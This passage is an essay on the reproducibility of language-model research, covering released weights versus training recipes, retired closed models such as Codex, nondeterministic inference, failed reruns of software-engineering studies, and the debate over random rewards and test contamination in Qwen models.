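Suppose a company announces a model that solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems, and credits a new training method. Anyone with the weights can check the score, but checking that the method produces such models requires training again, with the data, the code and the computing power. This is because the released model's score may be due to a lucky random start or to some unreported detail of the data.

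When models were small, researchers could retrain a model to test claims about both the model and its training method at once. High training costs are a good argument for publishing weights so that others can check findings about particular models, but weights alone cannot confirm a claim about a training method.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished the released version of BERT, a small language model from Google, from the recipe used to train it. They called the 2018 release the "artifact" and the recipe the "procedure", and pointed out that most published results rested on a small number of released models. To study the procedure, they trained 25 new copies of BERT, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. They could not get the exact original training text, so they used a more recent version that other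 researchers had collected in the same way.

On most tests the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. But it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions, and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. This may be due to chance or to small differences in how the two teams trained their models. Either way, anyone who had only the original weights would have misjudged the recipe on those two tests. Training each copy took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours for all 25.

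Repeating training runs gets harder as models grow. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial data helps a model that then learns from ordinary text. The researchers trained most versions only once, because the experiments with 3-billion-weight models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. In the setting that mattered most, they trained three copies with each method. The main gain was steady, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. A smaller effect, on how well the models retrieve text word for word, appeared in two copies and reversed slightly in the third. With the weights of a single copy, outsiders could have confirmed its scores but not learned that the smaller effect was unstable.

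DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, but not its training data or settings. Outsiders could therefore check R1's scores but had to train models themselves to find out whether the recipe worked. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys the groups that tried. DeepSeek had also trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, many of them R1's own worked solutions, and kept those examples private. The Light-R1 project collected about 76,000 R1 solutions to mathematics problems and trained a model with 32 billion weights on them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this model scored 73.0% and DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 72.6%.

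Light-R1 used different data and got nearly the same result, which is better evidence for the method than a rerun on DeepSeek's own files. It also relied on models with published weights, since R1 generated the solutions and the training started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. So weights do help outsiders test one kind of claim about methods, namely what to do with a model after pretraining, the stage that usually costs the most.

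Weights from before and after a stage of training are especially useful. Many researchers believed that reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for each correct answer, gives the model new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared released models with versions trained this way. They let each model try every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

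That conclusion is well supported only for the models tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. Researchers can use weights to find out what a particular training run added, but they need more training runs to learn what reinforcement learning could add with a better training method.

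Released weights also let researchers check a claim about a method without retraining a model. If the evidence for the method is one model's score, re-testing that model can undermine the claim. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published variants of a small DeepSeek model that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. The developers of one variant, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15% on mathematics tests, but the re-test found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. Only one variant, DeepScaleR, did robustly better.

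### When only closed models have the newest abilities

Scientists who study only models they can download may end up studying outdated systems. Millière and Buckner, though they complain about secrecy, write that some abilities may appear only at the largest scale, so researchers cannot assume that findings from smaller open models will hold for the biggest commercial ones.

Research on language models already lags behind the best models available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, where possible, placed the tested models on a capability index from Epoch AI. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. This lag is growing by about four points a year. About half of the abstracts still drew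 conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers do not report when they ran their tests. In the 746 papers that do and whose models are on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any study with a newer model, so it does not show how many conclusions would change.

Gringras and Salahshoor's own examples suggest that open weights are not the main cause of this lag. Some of the papers they cite tested GPT-4o mini, a small closed model, when better closed models were available. Slow publication contributes too. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared. A 500-day-old study can still be right about the system it tested, and the audit recommends that authors separate what they measured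 on a given system from what they infer about current ones.

In some fields, researchers study different models from the ones practitioners use. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that 40.5% of the industry-track papers at a leading software engineering conference used only commercial models, compared with 21.2% of recent research-track papers on language models. One model's good performance on a task does not always carry over to another model, so the academic findings may not apply to the tools companies rely on.

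Michaelov and colleagues reply that a high published score is generally a poor reason to choose a closed model, since nobody can compare the score fairly with those of other models. They would still let researchers use a closed model as an upper baseline, to show what some system can already do. That works for questions about what is possible today, but researchers who want to know how the most capable systems work inside, perhaps to judge whether they are safe, have to study an open model and hope the findings carry over.

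Evidence on whether findings about one model apply to others is mixed. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took tools for reading or steering one model's internal activity and moved them to other models. One tool was a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to decline a request. They tested 110 pairs of models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights and found that tools could transfer, though how well depended on the text used to match the two models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of models' internal activity on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Findings about how models take in text should therefore carry over, but findings about how they reason probably will not.

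Armstrong and colleagues' method also requires access to the internal activity of both models. An outsider can use the method to transfer a finding from a small open model to a large open one, but not to a closed one unless the developer gives researchers deeper access.

### Replication across models

Even a perfect rerun may establish very little. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued against a proposal that authors in machine learning should submit everything needed to rerun their experiments. In Drummond's view an exact rerun is the weakest possible check, useful mainly for catching fraud, and the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more its agreement counts. (Drummond uses the two words in the opposite of ACM's senses.)

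Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer saw that the timing of the eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations. Most of them accepted his only after 1729, when Bradley noticed shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could explain. Timing Io again would have confirmed Rømer's figures but would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

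Rerunning an experiment on the same weights repeats a measurement of the same model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked across many models for attention heads that attend mostly to the token just before the current one. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Trott used four sizes of model from Pythia, a fully open family, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had nine copies that differed in their random seed, and Trott used 16 checkpoints from each copy. A laptop was enough to run them all.

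The heads emerged at about the same point in models of every size, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Anyone with the weights of one copy could confirm that its head is in layer 3, but this might not be true of the next copy. Trott needed checkpoints from many training runs to discover that the timing is more stable than the location, and few developers publish such checkpoints.

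Researchers who use language models as instruments face a similar difficulty. Political scientists, for example, have models sort thousands of texts into categories and then run statistics on the results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show with three datasets that the choice of how to measure can change the sign of a statistical relationship. Rerunning one model would then reproduce a conclusion that another reasonable choice reverses. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend using several models, running each several times, and comparing the spread of results rather than expecting identical output. Similarly, Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, write that in medical imaging an explanation for a disease is more credible when several independent models produce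 it.

This is a strong argument against treating a successful rerun as conclusive, but a weaker one against publishing weights. Replicating a finding across models requires access to several models, and research on their inner workings requires the weights of each. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want their several models to be open-weight so that other researchers can return to the same versions later. Behavioural findings are easier to replicate because researchers can also use closed models, and a pattern found in ten models still has support when a provider retires one.

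When a replication fails, researchers can also use the original weights to find out whether the first result was a mistake or was true only of that model. Honest mistakes are probably more common than the fraud Drummond had in mind. For example, Parra's script cut off the wrong end of the text, an error that a rerun would correct.

A single model can also be worth studying for its own sake. Trott quotes interpretability researchers who wrote in 2020 that, if findings mostly fail to carry over from one model to another, the field would have to concentrate on a handful of models "of particular societal importance" and hope that they stop changing every year. ChatGPT and Gemini are among the models that best fit that description today. Hundreds of millions of people use them, but nobody outside the companies can download their weights.

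## What happened to published studies that used closed models

### The withdrawal of Codex

Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, was offered as a free trial from August 2021, and academics used it heavily. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retired models, the company announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would withdraw Codex that Thursday. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in the abstract. They thought the true number was higher, because they had searched only one preprint server and could not see papers still being written.

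After complaints, OpenAI said on Twitter that it had not realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI chose whom to admit and promised access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI lists a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for the main Codex model, so the admitted researchers apparently had about nine more months.

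OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this does not help anyone checking an old result. If a Codex finding fails to appear on GPT-3.5, nobody can tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models differ. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, goes further, writing that every paper based on Codex lost its reproducibility. That is a little too strong, since anyone can still recalculate the statistics if a paper published Codex's answers.

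The date on which researchers lose access to a closed model also depends on the provider and on whether they have used the model before. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, but Microsoft, which sold the same models through its own cloud, kept them until 14 June. OpenAI kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 running until 26 March 2026, far longer than the three months it had first promised for such dated versions. But from 10 January 2024 only existing users could reach it, so an independent group that had never used that version could not use it to check earlier results.

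### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts on eight tasks. Both models' results changed a lot on one of these, recognising prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on that task fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, according to a summary by the software company Nanonets.

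Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the change of guess caused a collapse in accuracy. The drop disappeared on a test of 500 composite numbers.

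The result for programs had a similar cause. The June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks, which stopped the programs from running as delivered. With the marks removed, GPT-4's score rose from 50% in March to 70% in June, according to a discussion at AI as Normal Technology. But the prompt had asked for only code, and the March version followed that instruction while the June version did not. That is a real change, even if the code itself was better. The researchers revised their paper on 1 August 2023 in response to the criticism.

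In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but that its behaviour had changed for certain prompts and slightly different prompts were now necessary. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI also conceded that performance on some tasks might have got worse, while most of its measures had improved.

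A published experiment has fixed prompts, so a rerun on a changed model can fail to reproduce the result even if the new model is just as capable. Such a failure is weak evidence against the original conclusion, since slightly rewording the prompts might bring the result back.

### Model retirement in biomedical research

The retirement of Codex affected perhaps a hundred papers. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem across biomedicine. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for research articles from January 2022 to March 2026, and had a language model read 61,077 abstracts and list the models each study used. They kept the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting one mention for each model a paper used. For each mention, they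 compared the paper's publication date with the date the provider retired the model or planned to.

Commercial closed models with a published retirement schedule made up 77.7% of mentions, and open-weight models made up 12.2%. The rest were consumer products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no visible versions. Closed systems therefore accounted for almost 88% of mentions, and OpenAI's models for 65.7%.

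In 41.6% of mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of publication or had already passed. Where a model had a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. In 2.9% of mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. That share was much higher for some models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. Peer review can take up most of the time that a model is available.

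The 41.6% is probably too low because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date. OpenAI had not announced one when they checked in July, but in October it announced that it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini, on 14 January 2027. If every paper that used either model fell inside the two-year window, the share would rise to about 58%. The true figure is somewhat lower than that, since GPT-4o papers from 2024 fall outside the window.

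The other reason is that Wolfrath and colleagues gave each model one retirement date, though providers retire a model's versions separately. Their date for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 23 October 2026, but OpenAI retired the March and June 2023 versions on 13 September 2024. If a paper published in January 2024 used the June version, OpenAI retired that version within eight months of publication. Wolfrath and colleagues counted it as available for almost three years after publication, so they left the paper out of the at-risk group.

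The count also excludes papers whose abstracts give only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names don't identify a version. Some of these papers may give the version in the main text, but those that don't are harder to repeat than any paper in the 41.6%.

Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used a closed model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in the program that read the abstracts. OpenAI will shut down that version in January, but they ran it through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft sets its own shutdown dates, so the model may remain available there a little longer. They tested the program on only 50 papers. It was right 96.2% of the time, and most of its errors were models it had missed. Since the abstracts are public, another group could repeat the extraction with a different model.

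A retirement date shows that a rerun will become impossible, but not that the result was wrong or that anybody would have tried to rerun it. Wolfrath and colleagues repeated none of the 5,242 studies. They also assumed that open-weight models never retire, which is reasonable if somebody keeps a copy, so the 12.2% could not have added to the total at risk. The study therefore measures how exposed biomedical research is to providers' decisions, not how often open-weight studies fail for other reasons.

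### Trying to repeat software engineering studies

The best evidence on actual failures comes from *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025). They started with 85 papers that ran experiments with language models, 78 from one leading software engineering conference in 2024 and seven from another. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed at first to come with complete code and data, but only five were usable. Angermeir and colleagues repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500, and checked whether the published figure was within the range that covered 95% of their own results. They did not ask the original authors for help.

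None of the five studies reproduced fully. Two did so in part.

| What the study tested | A published figure | 95% range in the reruns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | 79.9% of translations from Python correct | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | 16.38 for Python summaries with the new method | 14.51–15.49 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 11.8 on a test of equivalence to the right pattern | 7.5–9.2 | 21 of 26 figures outside the range |
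| Finding security flaws in C and C++ programs | 75.2% precision | 53.1–81.5% | About two-thirds of figures inside the range |
| Sorting computer log messages | 0.953 on one set of logs | 0.952–0.953 | 25 of 32 figures inside the range |

The reruns cost less than $600 altogether, so computing costs were not the obstacle. The attempt mostly failed before any model was rerun, for reasons that released weights would not have fixed. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Eight did not name the model they had used.

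Thirteen of the 18 promising studies then could not be run. Angermeir and colleagues list the problems they met in each, and only three of the lists include a retired model. In the other ten studies, scripts were missing, instructions were incomplete, or the code depended on software libraries that had since changed and whose versions had not been recorded. Of the three with a retired model, two also had broken code and one also relied on an outside service that had since changed. Released weights could have helped with at most those three, and only after somebody had fixed the other faults.

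Five studies did run, and closed models could explain all three of the clear failures among them. The version of GPT-4 used in the translation study was not recorded, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess, and chose the June 2023 version. Most of the code-summary study ran on Codex and could not be checked. Its remaining comparison used GPT-3.5 Turbo, again with no version given, and the rerun changed the conclusion as well as the numbers. The study's method adds extra information about the program to the prompt, and was originally reported to beat a simpler prompt in all three languages tested. On a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method still won slightly for Java but lost for Python and PHP.

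The search-pattern paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and Angermeir and colleagues ran the newer version. Most of their figures differed from the published ones, but the trends were the same. For instance, the model still did better with ten attempts than with one.

Other causes could explain the same three failures. Angermeir and colleagues had to rebuild the evaluation code for the search-pattern study, guess the settings for the code-summary study and assemble the language software for the translation study. With the original weights, they could have held the model fixed and found out which of these mattered. Without them, even a gap as wide as 80% against 50% may come from a changed model, a mistake in the original paper or a mistake in the rerun.

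One of the partial successes, the security study, is also somewhat suspect, because the precision of a single set-up varied between 50% and 82% over 30 runs of the same model. Almost any published figure would fall inside a range that wide. The original authors had run their experiment twice. Fixed weights would not remove this variation if the program still picked tokens at random.

The sample is small and comes from two conferences in one year, and Angermeir and colleagues chose to include only studies that used OpenAI's models. They picked the seven papers from the second conference because ACM had given them badges for their materials, and they expected those studies to be easier to repeat. Half of the papers in the full set that had ACM's badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

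### What 640 papers left out

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked at many more studies in less depth in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*. They read 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, opened any accompanying code and data, and recorded signs that a study would be hard to repeat. They found at least one such sign in 86.7% of the papers.

Problems with access or licences were the most common, at 35.9%, followed by missing or unusable code at 35.5%. Version details for models, data or software were missing from 32.2% of papers, and 21.1% did not properly describe the computing environment. Only 9.2% had what Siddiq and colleagues call a model problem, such as unavailable weights or missing prompts and settings.

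The categories do not separate problems caused by closed models from other problems, so the 9.2% does not show that closed models hardly matter. Reliance on a commercial API counts as an access problem, and so does a vague licence on a study's own code, so the 35.9% mixes studies that released weights would help with studies that a clearer licence would fix. The versioning figure likewise covers both unspecified GPT-4 versions and unrecorded software libraries. Siddiq and colleagues put missing prompts in the model category and report that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, yet they count only 59 papers with any model problem, so they must have applied a more lenient rule than the one they describe.

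Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while versioning problems reached 40.8%. Access problems were at 49.6% in 2024 and 40.2% in 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the growth in versioning and access problems to commercial models. But their sample also changed. Papers up to January 2024 came from a wide mix of journals, conferences and preprints, and later ones came only from three top conferences, so some of the improvement in code may reflect those conferences' stricter standards.

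Siddiq and colleagues recommend that any study of a closed model also include at least one open model, so that part of the work can still be repeated if the closed model is withdrawn. About half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined did not include an open model.

None of these studies compared the reproducibility of papers that used open-weight models with that of papers on similar tasks that used closed ones. Trying to rerun both kinds would show how many more results can be reproduced when the weights are available. Angermeir and colleagues could have learned this from the 16 papers in their set that did not use OpenAI's models, but they left those out to keep the set-up uniform. Until someone runs the comparison, the effect of closed models on reproducibility has to be inferred. The software engineering evidence suggests that closed models do make results harder to reproduce,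 but less so than unpublished code does. If researchers get better at publishing code, model access will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Are researchers moving to open weights?

Downloadable models have been available to scientists for years, and more scientists now use them. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for papers that used language models rather than just mentioning them, and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026.

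Dunivin separates papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, from papers that used several. Papers that compare several families routinely include open models, as 87.2% did in 2026, so single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers choose when they need an instrument. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families had reached 44.0% by then, and Qwen made up half of that.

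Dunivin's figure looks very different from the 12.2% that Wolfrath and colleagues found, but the two measure different things. Wolfrath and colleagues pooled four years of biomedical abstracts, and most of the growth in open-weight use is recent. Dunivin's figure covers every field, including computer science, where researchers routinely run downloaded models. Medical researchers may also have been slower to switch, though neither study tests this.

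Dunivin argues that the shift has little to do with a commitment to open science. Researchers at Chinese institutions account for much of it. After adjustment for field and date, 37.1% of their single-family papers in 2026 used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. But they used open models from elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama, slightly less than others did (15.0% against 18.5%), whereas a preference for openness itself should have led them to use those more as well. Price, performance, language and what colleagues already use probably explain more of the choice. Dunivin acknowledges that the data contain no direct evidence of motives, and many papers lack information on where their authors work.

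A researcher's reason for choosing an open model hardly matters for reproducibility. Someone who picked Qwen because it was cheap has still used a model that others can download. Reproducibility does depend on how they ran the model and what else they used, but Dunivin's data include only the model family. A study of an open model may still depend on a closed one, since many researchers now have one language model grade another's answers, and Blankvoort points out that they often pick closed models as graders. When the provider retires the grader, nobody can score new answers in the same way, even if the model under test is still available.

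Researchers who use open-weight models through online services bring back some of the uncertainty they meant to avoid. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested whether models know less about some countries than others. Hung chose four open-weight models so that others could repeat the work, then sent 35,880 queries to them through commercial services. Early queries to Llama 4 went to a service that ran a compressed copy, and later ones went to a different service. Some queries to Qwen also went to a second version of the service. Hung accessed Mistral's model under a name ending in "latest", which the company can switch to a newer model at any time.

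Hung recorded the exact version behind that name, and the changes of service, so another group knows which weights to download. That group would still be rerunning the experiment under slightly different conditions, and a small difference in the scores could come from the compression. Hung could have avoided this by running all four models on rented GPUs, but the largest has 675 billion weights and would need a whole server.

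## What experiments on released models show, and what weights leave out

Hung could not always tell which copy of a model had answered. Researchers who run downloaded weights on their own GPUs know which model they are using, but they can still get different answers from one run to the next.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Researchers who want a repeatable result set the program to always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness. In theory, the same weights and prompt should then produce the same text every time.

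In practice they often don't, because a GPU stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

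Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs of the same weights on the same question. One gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore chose different words, and their answers diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models with randomness turned off under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The most sensitive was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the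 four models had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Differences this small probably contributed little to the failed reruns in software engineering, where one score fell from about 80% to about 50%.

Yuan and colleagues got these results with the two-byte numbers that researchers commonly use to run models. With four-byte numbers, the 7-billion-weight model's standard deviation fell to zero on the AIME and 0.12 points on MATH-500. Four-byte weights take twice as much memory, so the team wrote a program that stores the weights in two bytes and does the arithmetic in four.

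Thinking Machines Lab explained why answers from a shared service vary so much. A GPU that processes exactly the same batch twice gives identical results. But a server groups together the prompts of whoever is using it at that moment, so the batch size depends on traffic, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with something else. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of the same fix for SGLang, a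 popular program for running models.

The fix works only if the GPU type and software version stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the remaining causes of variation. Two laboratories with the same weights should therefore compare averages over several runs, unless their hardware and software also match. Users of a closed model cannot control the hardware or software it runs on.

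### Random rewards that worked almost as well as true ones

A result can also be reproduced in every rerun and still not mean what its discoverers thought. This happened in 2025 with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a program rewards correct solutions and training makes them more likely. Much of this research used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had open weights and were good at mathematics.

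In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program that checks answers with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and measured how much its score on MATH-500 rose.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
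| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss worked almost three-quarters as well as rewards for correct answers. The same worthless rewards did little for Llama and Olmo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also re-tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, one of which trains on a single solved problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others. So at least some researchers had apparently credited their method with gains that depended on a property of Qwen.

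Shao and colleagues suspected that training was drawing out a habit that Qwen had already learned. Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. During training with any of the worthless rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

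A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with the same set-up and weights and saw the same pattern, which is a successful reproduction by ACM's definition. But they suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen's training text had included the test questions. Alibaba has not published that text, so they could not search it for the questions. Instead they gave the model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it wrote the missing part word for word.

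| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, an American mathematics competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could complete questions from the older tests but not from the two that appeared after its training. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, most of which nobody could solve without the missing text. This is strong but indirect evidence of contamination. Shao and colleagues' own results are also consistent with contamination, since the worthless rewards changed Qwen's score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

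Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from the prompt format. Researchers usually test Qwen with a chat format that the basic version of the model had never seen in training, and this lowered its starting score. Without the format, the basic version scored about as high as the trained version eventually did.

To rule out contamination, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated random arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced small and unstable ones at best. Their conclusion that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500 is a little too strong, because the experiment also differed in other ways. The new problems were pure calculation, and the correct reward measured how close an answer was instead of marking it right or wrong.

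### How a coin toss could teach anything

One proposed mechanism depends on the training algorithm's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so on average these pushes cancel out. But the algorithm also pulls the probability back if it goes past the limit.

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and they pull equally in both directions. At 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can act and the net effect is to raise the token's probability. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, including memorised answers. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published in 2026 also attributes the gains to this bias, though it emphasises habits such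 as writing code.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to particular layers of Qwen, where training with wrong rewards activates memorised answers. The controls, Llama and Olmo 2, showed no such effect. Another group can repeat the study on the same model because it needs only the weights and the analysis code, which is public. Wu and colleagues also needed only the weights for their work on token probabilities, which providers of closed models generally hide.

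Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They calculated that the bias from the limits is too small to teach a model anything, and reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Their main test was again MATH-500, though, and QwQ, like Qwen, comes from Alibaba, so the evidence for gains without contamination comes mostly from Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

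Open weights exposed this problem quickly, because within weeks outsiders could repeat the experiment, test for memorised questions and compare Qwen with other models. But more than a year of experiments on the weights has not settled how much of the gain came from contamination. Alibaba could help a great deal by publishing the training text.

### What the training data adds

Ai2 built some of its Olmo 3 models, called RL-Zero, to remove this uncertainty. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-weight model before any post-training. It published all of that model's training text and removed practice problems that overlapped with either the text or the test questions, which left about 13,300 mathematics problems. With correct rewards, the model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose sharply in the first few hundred steps. With random rewards, its scores on every test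 stayed flat or fell. Ettinger and colleagues took this as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into the model's training.

Open training data also lets researchers check methods for detecting contamination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method for detecting whether a model has seen a set of questions. Checking it requires a model whose training text is known, and Ai2 documents that its Olmo models were trained on the practice questions of the MATH collection. All four of the method's measures flagged Olmo 3 with high confidence. For the older Olmo 2, two of the four gave only moderate confidence, at 0.88 and 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. If Qwen received a similar score, nobody outside Alibaba could tell whether the method had weakly detected real contamination or raised a false alarm.

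Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that used the institute's models in this way. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make progress look faster than it is. Another group searched the training text to find out how models reason about drug names, and a third tested whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own approach, but its claim that these studies needed a fully open model is plausible. A word-for-word completion test like Wu and colleagues' can detect exact copies of test questions, but probably not paraphrases.

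Ettinger and colleagues also used the data to explain why a model might not check its own answers. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two early versions of the model that had learned from different text. The version that had seen too few examples of reasoning never started to write longer solutions or check its answers. Someone with only the final weights would see that a model fails to check its work, but could not trace the failure to a lack of reasoning examples in its training text.

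### Following a model through its training

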